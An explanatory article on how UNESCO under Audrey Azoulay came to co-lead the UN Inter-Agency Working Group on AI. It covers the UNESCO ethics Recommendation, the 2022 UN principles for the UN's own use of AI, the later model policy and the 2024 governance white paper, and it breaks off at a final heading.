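# UNESCO under Audrey Azoulay and the UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI

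## How UNESCO came to co-lead the UN's work on AI

The Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (IAWG-AI) is a forum where United Nations organisations coordinate their work on AI. From October 2020 to October 2025 it worked under a committee of the UN's top coordination board. The United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) led it jointly. Audrey Azoulay, a former French culture minister, headed UNESCO from November 2017 to November 2025. The group's main products were a set of ethical principles for the UN's own use of AI in 2022 and a white paper on AI governance in 2024.

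### The agencies and their coordinating bodies

UNESCO, based in Paris, was founded to contribute to peace and security by promoting collaboration among nations in education, the sciences, culture, and communication and information, as its member states recalled in UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). ITU describes itself as the UN agency for digital technologies; its older work is on radio spectrum and telecommunications standards. Both are specialised agencies, and each answers to its own member states. The UN Secretary-General runs the UN Secretariat but does not supervise either agency's head.

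The heads of these organisations meet in the Chief Executives Board (CEB), the UN's highest internal coordination body. According to the board's *FAQ*, the Secretary-General chairs it, 31 organisations belong to it, and only their executive heads attend its two meetings a year. Senior officials do the preparatory work in two committees. The High-level Committee on Programmes (HLCP), to which the working group reported, deals with policy and programmes. The High-level Committee on Management (HLCM) deals with administration, such as budgets, staff, procurement and information technology, which includes much of UN offices' own use of AI.

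Neither the UN Chief Executives Board (CEB) nor its committees can give orders to a member organisation. The CEB describes the UN as a decentralised system in which each body has its own constitution, mandate, governing bodies and budget, and it undertakes to leave those mandates intact. An agency can decline to join a common position. The International Monetary Fund opted out of endorsing the CEB's *A United Nations system-wide strategic approach and road map* (2019) because of its own mandate and legal status, according to a footnote in the plan. Leading a working group in this system therefore means convening meetings and managing the drafting of documents, without authority over the other members.

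### ITU's road map and UNESCO's mandate

The UN Chief Executives Board (CEB) took up AI at a retreat in Manhasset, New York, on 8 and 9 November 2017, in a session on "frontier technologies" that also covered cyberspace, biotechnology and new weapons. According to the board's *Summary of deliberations* (2018), the agency heads agreed that the UN was well placed to serve as an "ethical voice" on such technologies, and accepted a proposal by the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to draw up a road map for further work. Nobody had yet assigned the subject to UNESCO, whose head, Irina Bokova, was attending her last session before Azoulay succeeded her.

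ITU was given a system-wide task on AI before UNESCO was. Between April 2018 and April 2019, it coordinated a plan for capacity development, the UN's term for helping governments, especially in developing countries, acquire the means to use and regulate AI. ITU asked the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard University, for an independent contribution, which the UN Chief Executives Board (CEB) credits as key to ITU's role in leading the work. The UN's High-Level Committee on Programmes approved the plan in April 2019, and the CEB endorsed it in May.

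The plan divides capacity into four layers: infrastructure; data; human skills; and policy, law and human rights. It sorts the proposed measures by how well people understand the effects of the technology. Where the effects are clear, UN bodies should act at once, for example by helping to bring broadband to the half of the world that was then offline. Where there are only strong hypotheses, they should collect evidence. Where almost everything is uncertain, they should leave room for experiment within guardrails. One of the plan's three priorities is to promote the ethical development and application of AI. It says that "new normative standards" might be necessary to make algorithmic decisions fair and accountable, but not who should write them.

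By then UNESCO was preparing to do so. In a press release carried by Panorama.am (2021), UNESCO credited Azoulay with launching the project in 2018. Her public statements from the time support the date, though a press office can be expected to credit its organisation's head. In a December 2018 essay in the UN's magazine, the *UN Chronicle* (United Nations, 2018), Azoulay observed that businesses, science academies, governments and international bodies were all calling for an ethical framework for AI, with too little coordination among them. She argued that because the issue was global, reflection on it had to be global too, to avoid "a 'pick-and-choose' approach to ethics". She wanted UN funds, agencies and programmes to take part.

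That argument supports having a global forum, but Azoulay also needed a reason to place it at UNESCO, which she called the "natural home" for the debate. She relied on the organisation's record. UNESCO had produced declarations on the human genome in 1997 and on bioethics in 2005, and its advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology had reported on robotics in 2017. She said only that the discussions "could eventually lead" to a set of key principles if member states agreed.

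Azoulay was less tentative three months later, when she opened a conference on AI at UNESCO's headquarters on 4 March 2019. She said that the issues AI raises "are not technological" and concern "our own humanity", and that the time was "more than ripe" to define ethical principles, as Speech Technology's *Participants at Global UNESCO Conference on Artificial Intelligence Urge Rights-based Governance* reported. This framing favoured an organisation for education, science and culture over one for telecommunications.

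In November 2019, UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, instructed the Director-General to prepare an international recommendation on the ethics of AI. Azoulay appointed 24 independent experts in March 2020 to draft it, and UNESCO (2020) announced in April that they had begun work. They served in a personal capacity rather than as government representatives. They met online because of the pandemic and finished a first version in early May.

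### The consultation of July 2020

HLCP had planned to meet at UNESCO's headquarters in April 2020, where UNESCO would lead a discussion on the ethics of AI. The pandemic prevented this. Guy Ryder, the committee's chair and then head of the International Labour Organization, agreed with UNESCO to hold a separate online meeting on AI ethics on 29 July. Gabriela Ramos, UNESCO's Assistant Director-General for Social and Human Sciences, moderated it. India Education Diary's *UN System wide consultation on Ethics of AI*, which reproduced UNESCO's account, reported that 37 UN entities attended.

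Most of the meeting concerned the experts' draft. A drafting group of twelve UN bodies, led by UNESCO and including ITU, had prepared joint comments on it. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes on its virtual consultation* (2020) shows broad support for the comments and many requests to go further. Several members wanted the text to suggest that the world needed a stronger international legal framework. Others asked for more on children's rights, gender bias, the environment and the duties of companies. Some wanted definitions of "ethics" and "artificial intelligence", since ambiguity could hinder implementation. Ramos resisted defining the terms because she doubted that the UN system had agreed definitions of either and thought the attempt might distract from the text's purpose.

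The idea of the working group came up when the committee turned to what the UN system should do next. A discussion paper by the same drafting group, which UNESCO led, proposed an inter-agency working group on UNESCO's chosen subject, the ethics of AI, "for which UNESCO could play a lead coordinating role".

Members liked the idea of a group but disagreed about its scope. Some wanted to limit it to AI ethics. Other proposals would have widened it to other AI questions such as data protection and sustainability, to the ethics of other new technologies such as biotechnology and neurotechnology, or to digital matters in general, including connectivity. The scope affected the leadership, because a wider group would cover subjects that other agencies had a stronger claim to lead on. Members suggested several entities as possible co-leaders alongside UNESCO, but the UN Chief Executives Board does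 not name them.

Under a separate agenda item, Preetam Maloor, head of ITU's emerging technologies division, reported on the 2019 road map. ITU was matching existing UN projects against the road map to find gaps, taking stock of AI resources with the UN Environment Programme, and preparing a third compendium of UN activities on AI. Two agencies were now running system-wide exercises on AI under one committee, and members stressed the need to avoid duplication.

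### The working group

HLCP made the decision at its next regular session, held on 1 and 14 October 2020 according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of 40th Session* (2020). The committee created a time-limited working group on artificial intelligence, co-led by UNESCO and ITU. The group's title no longer included the word "ethics". Its subject was wider than in the July paper, and UNESCO now shared the leadership instead of holding it alone.

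HLCP appears to have joined two existing lines of work and left each under the agency already leading it. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* supports this reading. It describes a group that was to bring together expertise for both the work on ethics and the capacity-building road map, and that "combines the ethical and technological pillars" of the UN. UNESCO brought the work on ethics, and ITU brought technology, capacity-building and a large network. ITU (2021) counted 38 UN partner agencies in AI for Good, its platform and annual summit for practical uses of AI.

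The division was never strict. ITU's road map included ethics among its priorities, and Ramos had told the July meeting that ethical principles would need capacity-building and policy support to have any effect. Each agency therefore had a reason to work in the other's area.

The group first met in March 2021 and approved its terms of reference, which HLCP then endorsed. The UN Chief Executives Board's *HLCP Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (2020-2025)* lists four tasks:

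- to help UN bodies exchange information with one another;
- to strengthen the UN system's internal capacity on AI;
- to complement and contribute to existing efforts;
- to help agencies cooperate when they build capacity in member states.

These tasks involve exchange and support, and none would allow the group to set rules for governments or to approve or stop another agency's AI project. The early work plan was still broad, with sub-teams on ethics and human rights, capacity development, procurement guidelines, education, justice, industry and foresight.

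Membership of the UN Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence grew, although the available counts are approximate. The group's 2024 *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* gave "over 40" UN entities. After the group's mandate under HLCP had ended, the UN Chief Executives Board's overview *Artificial intelligence* gave nearly 50, and ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI* gave over 50. All three figures exceed the Board's 31 member organisations, presumably because the group included offices that have no seat of their own on the Board. The 2020 drafting group had included two such offices, the Secretariat's Department of Economic and Social Affairs and the Secretary-General's data innovation initiative, Global Pulse.

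Ramos co-chaired the group for UNESCO, in its later years with Tomas Lamanauskas, ITU's Deputy Secretary-General. Azoulay was a member of the CEB as head of UNESCO, while the committees and working groups were for officials whom the heads nominated, so it is hard to say what she personally did for the working group. According to the account of the July 2020 meeting, the Director-General had appointed the experts, and Ramos presented the proposals, answered objections and summed up. Azoulay may well have approved UNESCO's bid to lead, as one would expect of an agency head, but the published documents attribute the proposal to the drafting group.

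### The UNESCO Recommendation

The experts delivered a revised draft in September 2020, and governments negotiated the text in April and June 2021. According to UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021), governments proposed so many amendments that the first session did not reach parts of the draft, and the chairperson set up open-ended working groups for the issues that divided them. The General Conference adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (the UNESCO Recommendation) on 23 November 2021, on behalf of 193 member states.

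The text is not binding. The General Conference recommends that states apply the provisions "on a voluntary basis", through whatever laws or other measures their constitutions require. The text covers only ethical issues "within UNESCO's mandate", but it is still wide-ranging. It sets out values and principles and then eleven areas of policy, from ethical impact assessment and data to labour and health.

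Some of the final text matches what UN agencies had asked for in July 2020, including separate policy areas on the environment and gender. Ramos's view on definitions prevailed, and the text expressly declines to give a single definition of AI. The agencies' comments do not account for all of this, because the experts' first version already had material on several of these points and governments later rewrote much of the draft. More important for the working group, UNESCO now had an ethical text that nearly every government in the world had agreed to. The group used it in 2022 as the basis for the UN principles.

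Azoulay's statement on the adoption began, "The world needs rules for artificial intelligence to benefit humanity" (Global Issues, *193 countries adopt the first global agreement*, 2021). She said states were responsible for applying the text at their own level, while UNESCO would support them and ask them to report regularly on their progress. This role is modest for an international organisation and accurately reflects what a recommendation permits.

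In March 2023, more than a thousand technology experts and workers called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. UNESCO's position was that self-regulation by the industry would not be enough, the news agency dpa reported in Ghana News Agency's *UNESCO calls for stronger ethical rules for artificial intelligence*. Azoulay still wanted governments to apply the text they already had. "It is high time to implement the strategies and regulations at national level," she said in the statement that Fox News published.

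## The 2022 principles for the UN's own use of AI

UNESCO's member states wrote the Recommendation mainly for themselves, as users and regulators of AI. UN organisations use AI too, for example to plan humanitarian relief and translate documents. When HLCP met online on 28 July 2022, its chair, Guy Ryder, said the UN system now had to show its commitment to AI ethics in practice. The committee considered ten draft principles for the UN's own use of AI.

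### Drafting and approval

A workstream of the working group drafted the principles, according to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). UNESCO led the workstream with the UN Secretariat's Office of Information and Communications Technology (OICT). ITU, the working group's other co-leader, did not lead the workstream. OICT was a practical partner because technology offices would have to apply much of the text.

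Clare Stark of UNESCO and Lambert Hogenhout of OICT presented the draft, which they and officials from several other UN bodies had adapted from the UNESCO Recommendation. The working group expected a common standard to make it easier for agencies to share data and work together on AI systems. According to the UN Chief Executives Board's account of the meeting, members generally supported the draft. They welcomed the inclusion of human rights in every principle, and that the principles covered buying AI as well as developing and using it. Purchasing mattered because outside developers had built most of the AI systems in use at the UN.

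Members also asked what would follow approval. Some called for legal accountability mechanisms and a way to monitor compliance, and participants discussed when enforcement would be appropriate. Others asked for certification of AI systems before deployment, guidance for particular sectors, and funding to implement the principles. Stark and Hogenhout agreed that organisations needed more guidance, said the workstream would work on it next, and acknowledged that financing was an important question. The account contains no reply from them on enforcement or monitoring.

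HLCP approved the draft on condition that members' comments were taken into account. The CEB, on which Azoulay sat, endorsed the principles in September 2022, ten months after UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation. The work probably moved quickly because UN officials were writing for their own organisations and governments did not have to negotiate the wording.

### What the ten principles require

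The principles apply throughout the life of an AI system, from design or purchase to use. Six of them are fairly general:

- Do no harm: organisations should not use AI in ways that cause or worsen harm to people, communities or the environment, and should monitor its unintended effects as well as its intended ones.
- Safety and security: they should identify and reduce risks at every stage.
- Fairness and non-discrimination: they should aim to share benefits, risks and costs justly, and prevent bias.
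- Sustainability: they should keep assessing the environmental, economic and social effects of AI, including effects on future generations.
- Privacy, data protection and data governance: they must respect people's rights over their data, in line with the UN's existing principles on personal data.
- Inclusion and participation: they should consult the communities affected, starting when they decide what a system is for.

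The principle of defined purpose, necessity and proportionality requires an organisation to justify both its decision to use AI and its choice of method. The use must serve a legitimate aim within the organisation's mandate and go no further than that aim requires. In human rights law, necessity usually depends on whether a less intrusive method would work, and proportionality on whether the benefit justifies the intrusion. Either test may show that the organisation should not use AI at all, but the organisation that wants the system applies the tests itself.

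The principle of human autonomy and oversight requires that staff be able to supervise a system, decide whether and when to use it, and override its decisions. As a rule, organisations must not let AI make decisions about life and death or other decisions that affect people's fundamental human rights. The words "as a rule" allow exceptions, but the text lists none. It also does not specify how closely a person must examine a case for the decision to count as human.

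The principle of transparency and explainability comes close to giving individuals a right to an explanation. Organisations should tell people when AI makes or informs a decision that may affect their rights, entitlements, services or benefits, and give them access to the reasons and logic behind it in a form they can understand. Staff should also be able to trace how the system reached its result. This is difficult with many modern models because even their developers cannot fully explain them. HLCP members raised the problem of such "black-box" systems in July 2022. On a strict reading, an organisation that cannot explain a model's results should not use it to decide who receives a benefit.

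The principle of responsibility and accountability requires oversight, impact assessment, audit, due diligence (checking a system and its supplier for problems in advance) and protection for whistle-blowers. Whistle-blowers matter here because outsiders can rarely see how an agency's systems work, so an employee may be the first to notice a serious fault. A person or legal entity must be responsible for any decision based on AI, and organisations should investigate harm and respond to it.

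### Changes from the UNESCO Recommendation

The UNESCO Recommendation also has ten principles. Eight of them reappear as nine of the UN's ten.

| UNESCO Recommendation | UN principles | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality and do no harm | Do no harm; defined purpose, necessity and proportionality | Split in two, with a stated purpose added |
| Safety and security | Safety and security | Little change in substance |
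| Fairness and non-discrimination | Fairness and non-discrimination | Duties of governments removed |
| Sustainability | Sustainability | Measures against adverse effects added |
| Right to privacy, and data protection | Right to privacy, data protection and data governance | Link to the UN's own data principles added |
| Human oversight and determination | Human autonomy and oversight | Stricter |
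| Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability | Benefits and services named, but no route to a review |
| Responsibility and accountability | Responsibility and accountability | Investigation of harm added |
| Awareness and literacy | None | Dropped |
| Multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance and collaboration | Inclusion and participation | Replaced by a duty to consult |

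Many of these changes follow from the change of audience. The Recommendation gives governments tasks that a UN agency cannot perform, such as regulating the data generated within their territories or educating the public about AI. An employer's closest equivalent to public education is staff training, which moved from the principles to the list of follow-up work.

The UN principles are stricter than the Recommendation on life-and-death decisions. The Recommendation says that, as a rule, people "should not" cede such decisions to AI systems. The principles say "must not", and also cover other decisions that affect fundamental human rights. This is a considerable extension for organisations that decide who receives food, shelter or refugee protection.

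Elsewhere the UN text is weaker than the Recommendation. The Recommendation rejects the use of AI for mass surveillance and social scoring (rating people by their behaviour). The UN principles mention neither practice, although both would be hard to reconcile with the principles on harm, privacy and proportionality. The Recommendation also calls for an effective remedy against discrimination by algorithms. Under it, people affected by a decision should be able to put their case to a designated staff member who can "review and correct the decision". The UN principles keep the explanation of decisions but omit this review.

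### A hypothetical example: choosing who receives food

Suppose an aid agency has enough food for 40,000 of the 100,000 households in a district hit by drought. A company offers it a model that ranks households by need, using survey answers, satellite images and mobile phone records. Such uses of AI are a real concern for UN agencies. When the UN adopted the principles, the World Food Programme (WFP, 2022) welcomed them as a source of "greater certainty" in using AI for food security.

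Before buying the model, the agency must define the model's purpose and justify its use. It should ask whether a short questionnaire or selection by village committees would work as well, and whether the model needs phone records at all. It should check the supplier, arrange protection for the data, and consult people in the district about the purpose and the risks. The principles do not specify how much accuracy would justify the use of phone records, or whether the agency must follow the advice it receives. They also do not require any outside body to approve the purchase.

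Testing might then show that the model misses one group far more often than its average error rate suggests. Suppose that staff visit 1,000 households and find that 400 need food. The model misses 40 of these, or 10 per cent. It misses 15 of the 300 needy households with a phone (5 per cent), but 25 of the 100 without one (25 per cent). The principle of fairness requires the agency to address this difference. However, the principles set no maximum error rate and no measure of fairness, so the agency could retrain the model, visit every household without a phone, or decide that the remaining error is acceptable.

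Once the model is in use, the rule on human decisions applies. Losing a food ration affects a person's right to food and can threaten their life, so a member of staff must make the decision and be free to reject the model's ranking. But the principles set no minimum time or level of evidence for that decision. An official who has to confirm 500 households an hour has about seven seconds for each, which is hardly the meaningful opportunity to decide that the principles call for.

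A household that receives nothing should be told that a model informed the decision and given the reasons in a language and form it can understand. If an employee discovers that the agency knew about the error and ignored it, the agency should protect that employee from retaliation and investigate the harm. The principles, however, set no deadline for answering the household and give it no right to an independent appeal or to have the decision changed. An agency can offer all of these under its own rules. If it does not, the household can rarely turn to a national court, because UN organisations generally have immunity from lawsuits.

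### How far the principles bind

The principles take effect through the rules of each organisation, for example when its head issues an instruction to staff or changes the conditions for suppliers. The CEB's endorsement had some weight because the agency heads who gave it can usually start that process. However, it did not make the principles enforceable, and no UN body received the power to inspect an agency's AI systems or penalise an agency that ignored the principles.

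This restraint reflects the agencies' independence, which governments value. The United Nations (2025) recorded one delegation's view that UN organisations should not have to adopt system-wide approaches without the consent of their governing bodies. An enforceable code would have faced this objection at every agency. The voluntary text avoided it, but left HLCP without an answer to the members who wanted enforcement.

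The principles were also incomplete as working instructions, and paragraph 7 lists guidance still to be written. At the July 2022 meeting, Stark and Hogenhout recommended follow-up work on training, technical standards for developing AI, internal policies and oversight, and ways to assess whether a system complied. Without a way to assess compliance, two agencies could reach opposite conclusions about the same food-aid model while both claiming to follow the principles.

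The type of assessment had already been contentious for UNESCO. In *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI*, the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital said that UNESCO's planned "ethical impact assessment" could be positive, since it would rest on human rights law, but might distract from assessments based purely on human rights. The UN principles require impact assessment but do not specify which type. The presenters listed human rights due diligence as follow-up work, which would partly address the concern if agencies carried it out.

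### The HLCM task force and its model policy

HLCM, the committee for administration, made the next attempt to turn the principles into working rules. After a joint session of the two committees in October 2023, it set up a task force on the use of AI in the UN system. The task force was to write a model policy and find ways for agencies to share knowledge and technical staff. Officials from OICT, the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD) and the UN refugee agency chaired it, and UNESCO and ITU contributed.

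Michael Ibach of the UN Secretariat and Sarah Dwidar of the International Organization for Migration presented the model policy in Bern in October 2024. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Report of the High-level Committee on Management at its forty-eighth session* (2024) describes the policy as based on the UN principles. The policy covers ethics, governance, risk management, and monitoring and compliance. Its main addition is a risk scale from low to very high, with guidance on precautions and monitoring for each level. An agency could therefore treat a tool that summarises meetings differently from one that helps decide who gets food.

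The policy contains minimum standards, including mandatory risk assessments, but HLCM members endorsed it as a "non-mandatory guide" for organisations writing their own policies. A risk assessment becomes compulsory only when an organisation adopts a policy that requires it. This flexibility is practical because UN bodies differ widely in size and function, and a refugee agency faces risks that a postal union does not, but it also allows agencies with weak safeguards to keep them.

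HLCM members supported the policy but doubted that the UN could keep up with the AI market, which was already outpacing some of its efforts. They worried about dependence on large technology companies, whose prices and contract terms could limit the UN's freedom of action, and suggested that agencies negotiate and buy together. An agency buying alone may struggle to get the information about a commercial model that the principle of explainability requires, and joint purchasing would strengthen its position. Members also raised bias in recruitment, the effect of AI on UN jobs, and the need for common data standards.

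### The report on operational use

The task force's other product was the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Report on the Operational Use of AI in the UN System* (2024). IFAD and the World Food Programme led the work, most of it between January and June 2024. They held six working meetings and more than 20 consultation calls with UN bodies and networks, and more than 30 entities sent written comments. They also merged existing surveys and catalogues and removed duplicates to produce a list of 716 AI and AI-related projects from over 50 entities.

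The 716 projects show that AI was already in wide use across the UN. The task force called them a "sample snapshot" of a larger and growing number. The original lists came from different dates and used different methods, and the task force had to infer some of the categories. The catalogue did not assess compliance, so it does not show how many projects had passed a risk assessment or gave people an explanation.

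The report did find that agencies were developing and sharing practical tools. The World Intellectual Property Organization had written criteria for assessing the risks of commercial AI products. A group within HLCM's technology network had produced a questionnaire for deciding which uses of AI to pursue, and the network had issued guidance on generative AI, which produces text or images. These tools help with purchasing and planning, the areas where agencies have the most work left to do under the principles.

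HLCM endorsed the report and adopted the model policy, which it said should allow for periodic updates. It then closed the task force, whose mandate was complete, and left further work to existing bodies such as the technology network.

### Evidence of adoption

HLCM's decisions of October 2024 set no deadline for adopting an AI policy and did not ask organisations to report whether they had one. The committee therefore had no system-wide count of adopters. AI policy was not on the agenda when it met in Vienna a year later; the full agenda is in the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Report of the High-level Committee on Management at its fiftieth session* (2025). Staff representatives continued to follow the subject. The Federation of International Civil Servants' Associations (FICSA) had taken part in the task force's meetings, and its human resources committee's minutes from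 February 2026 refer to HLCM's work on an AI policy (FICSA, 2026).

The use of AI is much better documented. ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) counted 729 projects from 53 entities, up from 406 projects a year earlier. Six of the entities were reporting for the first time, so part of the increase may reflect fuller reporting. The total is close to the task force's 716, but the two counts used different methods, so their similarity does not show that growth had stopped.

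HLCP members raised concerns about funding in 2022, and money has since become scarcer. In autumn 2025, HLCM's finance network projected that the UN system's revenue would fall by 20 per cent between 2024 and 2026. Humanitarian organisations expected to cut between 13 and 28 per cent of their staff, and some expected to cut more. These organisations make many of the decisions for which the principles require human judgement. The cuts give them more reason to automate and leave them fewer people to check the results.

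## The 2024 white paper and the Secretary-General's Advisory Body

The UN principles apply only to the UN's own use of AI. By 2023, governments were discussing how to govern AI globally and whether that required a new international body. That October, António Guterres appointed outside experts to recommend options. The same month, the joint session of HLCP and HLCM that also led to the model policy asked the working group to survey the institutions and rules the UN already had.

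### Why there were two processes

In July 2023, Guterres told the Security Council that he would convene an advisory board on options for global AI governance, according to IISD's *Security Council Debates AI's Impacts on Peace, Sustainable Development*. He launched it on 26 October as the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body). Its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Carme Artigas, then a Spanish government official, and James Manyika, a Google executive, co-chaired it.

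HLCP and HLCM held their joint session in Copenhagen on 4 October, three weeks before the launch. Inger Andersen, head of the UN Environment Programme and by then HLCP's chair, led it with HLCM's chair, Catherine Pollard, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the HLCP-HLCM Joint Session* (2023). The Board's *HLCM 46th Session Final Report* (2023) records that the committees asked the working group for a white paper on existing institutions that could serve as models for governing AI, and on existing law and norms that could apply to it.

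Guterres could appoint the Advisory Body's members himself, but he could not direct the specialised agencies. The members had no agency's mandate to defend, so they were free to propose new institutions. The agencies knew the existing institutions better and had an interest in keeping their own roles. Some experts were already calling for a new AI organisation, and a survey would put the agencies' work on record before the Advisory Body made its proposals. The published documents do not give this as a motive, though they stress using the agencies' existing mandates.

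### The CEB discussion of November 2023

The agency heads discussed both projects at the UN Chief Executives Board's session in Manhasset on 9 and 10 November 2023. Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, moderated. According to the board's summary, Guterres expected the Advisory Body to make recommendations on AI's opportunities, risks and international governance. He hoped they would inform governments' negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, due for adoption in September 2024. Artigas argued that national and regional initiatives had concentrated on future safety risks, and that more had to be done about harm already occurring, for example to elections.

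The heads saw problems with every form of regulation. Self-regulation would not be enough, because nobody could enforce companies' voluntary commitments. Treaties would be difficult to negotiate and slow to amend, while companies might ignore non-binding instruments. They considered what a global mechanism might do, including setting and enforcing norms and monitoring compliance. They wanted an analysis of existing institutions to help choose a model.

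The CEB decided to offer HLCP's forthcoming work to the Advisory Body and to other discussions of AI governance. The decision did not oblige the Advisory Body to use that work. The summary does not attribute members' remarks to individual agency heads, so Azoulay's position is unknown.

### How the working group produced the white paper

The working group began its research in early October 2023. It reviewed published proposals for international AI bodies and surveyed 57 UN entities, of which 45 replied. It then interviewed ten of them for 45 to 60 minutes each, choosing them for reasons such as having instruments on AI or experience governing another complex field. The results are in the UN Chief Executives Board's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024), which has annexes on AI risks, the research method, the survey and the instruments the entities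 named.

Most respondents put data bias, discrimination and the digital divide among the three risks the UN should address first. Almost all wanted the UN to prioritize strengthening public administrations. Of the 37 surveyed UN entities that were using or exploring AI, 76 per cent had internal guidelines on it. The published results do not show whether those guidelines followed the UN principles.

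Respondents identified over 50 laws and other instruments that applied to AI or related subjects. The annex includes major treaties, such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but also a website on children's data and a guide to lean manufacturing. More than 100 ITU technical standards are listed as a single entry. None of the binding instruments on the list is specifically about AI. The working group said it had not assessed the instruments' quality or compared them with rules from outside the UN. The total therefore shows how many parts of the UN had relevant work, but not whether that work was adequate.

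### The argument for a networked approach

The first of the white paper's three focus areas covers the instruments themselves. The working group argued that much law already applied to AI, since human rights obligations do not depend on the technology involved. A biased automated hiring system, for example, could fall under the convention on discrimination against women. New treaties take years to negotiate, so the group saw guidance on applying existing ones as a quicker way to make progress.

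The second area covers what institutions do, from assessing scientific evidence to inspecting compliance. Here the group examined bodies that experts had proposed as models for governing AI, including the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets safety standards for air travel. ICAO cannot enforce its standards, but many countries have written them into national law. The group also cited *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and others, which notes that US authorities can bar a flight that does not comply with ICAO's standards.

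The group acknowledged that the comparison has limits. Countries have spent decades agreeing on aviation safety criteria, and an aircraft cannot fly until it meets them. Countries still disagree about safety thresholds for AI, while developers quickly release new systems, some of them open-source. The group nevertheless saw a case for minimum safety standards and certification, especially for high-risk systems. It also suggested that an international committee could hear complaints about harm from AI once people had exhausted the remedies in their own country. Its final recommendations are more cautious than the analysis and include neither idea.

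The third area covers lessons from how UN bodies make and update rules. ITU can approve a technical standard in as little as five weeks through a fast-track procedure. The International Labour Organization can amend its maritime convention without a new round of ratification, because changes apply to governments unless they opt out. The World Health Organization takes technical advice from companies when it writes guidance on AI, but gives them no vote. The working group conceded that it is harder to move this quickly when all member states must negotiate a text.

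The group used this material to argue for a "networked approach", in which several agencies share and coordinate the work of governing AI. Its main example was cybersecurity. ITU helps countries build technical defences, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime deals with cybercrime, the human rights office deals with effects on rights, and the disarmament office handles international security. AI affects at least as many fields, and a health agency is better placed than a general AI body to judge a diagnostic tool.

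This is a good argument for keeping specialist work with specialists, but it is less convincing on problems outside any agency's remit or on disputes between agencies. The group itself called for "further deliberations" on whether the UN could play a role in addressing existential risks to humanity and AI-driven attacks on states. Its evidence also came largely from agencies describing their own work, and all of them would keep their roles under a networked approach.

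The white paper's recommendations likewise required no new institution. The group wanted AI governance to be based on international law, including the UN Charter and human rights law, and to build on current UN initiatives. It advised the agencies to present their instruments to governments as one "toolbox", link their databases on AI policy, hire more AI experts and write or update their internal AI policies. It also proposed "sandboxes", controlled settings in which governments and others could test ways of assessing AI risks.

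### The place of the UNESCO Recommendation

The white paper discusses the UNESCO Recommendation first among instruments written specifically for AI. The working group called it an "overarching instrument" and a blueprint for ethical governance across sectors, while it presented most other agencies' work as specific to a sector or technical field. It also described the tools UNESCO had built around the Recommendation, including a readiness assessment that identifies gaps in a country's laws, skills and infrastructure. UNESCO was piloting the assessment in a first group of 50 countries. In Chile, it led to advice to update the laws on data protection and cybersecurity. The UN Development Programme had based its own readiness assessment on the Recommendation, which is better evidence of the Recommendation's influence within the UN than praise in a document UNESCO helped to lead.

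The group made international law, not the Recommendation, the foundation of the whole system, and its final recommendations do not mention the UNESCO text. A non-binding text could hardly outrank binding treaties, and a paper with contributions from more than 40 entities was unlikely to put one agency's instrument above the others.

### Contact between the two groups

The working group's preliminary findings reached the Advisory Body through Gill's office in December 2023. That month the Advisory Body published its interim report, which set out five principles for AI governance and seven functions that international institutions might perform. The working group in turn used the interim report as a source for the white paper.

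The main recorded exchange took place at HLCP's session in New York on 11 and 12 March 2024, which Philip Thigo, a member of the Advisory Body, joined by video. According to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its forty-seventh session* (2024), Thigo described the interim report and discussed what a new governance architecture might look like. He saw a role for the UN system, particularly in sector-specific uses of AI. Committee members replied that the Advisory Body could draw on the white paper, and some suggested the UNESCO Recommendation as a normative foundation.

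Ramos and Lamanauskas then presented the draft, also by video. The committee approved it, subject to final comments, and asked its secretariat to submit the finished paper to the Advisory Body. Andersen stressed that HLCP's work was distinct from that of the Advisory Body, which answered to the Secretary-General, but she wanted the paper finished in time to inform the experts' deliberations. The agencies could supply evidence but had no part in deciding what the Advisory Body would recommend.

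### What the Advisory Body recommended

*Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, appeared on 19 September 2024. Six of its seven recommendations propose creating a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network for capacity development, a global fund and a framework for data used to train AI. Governments later created versions of the panel and the dialogue.

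The seventh is an AI office in the UN Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General. The office would support the other new bodies, maintain contact with companies, researchers and civil society, and advise the Secretary-General while coordinating with the rest of the UN. The Advisory Body wanted it to be small and to use existing UN resources first. Agencies such as UNESCO and ITU could lend it staff. The Advisory Body chose the Secretariat partly because an office there would have connections across the UN "without being tied to one part of it", as an office inside UNESCO or ITU would be.

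The Advisory Body stopped short of recommending an international AI agency with powers to verify and enforce rules, but said that more serious risks might justify one later. Like the white paper, it supported a network of institutions that rested on international law and used the UN agencies' expertise, though the two differed on how much of that network had to be new.

| Task | White paper | Advisory Body |
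|---|---|---|
| Scientific advice | Strengthen existing UN networks | Create an independent scientific panel |
| Policy discussion | Use the UN's existing forums and convening power | Hold a new dialogue twice a year |
| Technical standards | Build on the work of ITU and other standards bodies | Create an exchange to compare standards and find gaps |
| Help for countries with few resources | Invest in skills, data and computing through the agencies | Link training centres in a network and create a global fund |
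| Coordination within the UN | Use existing inter-agency mechanisms | Create an office under the Secretary-General |

### How much the white paper influenced the result

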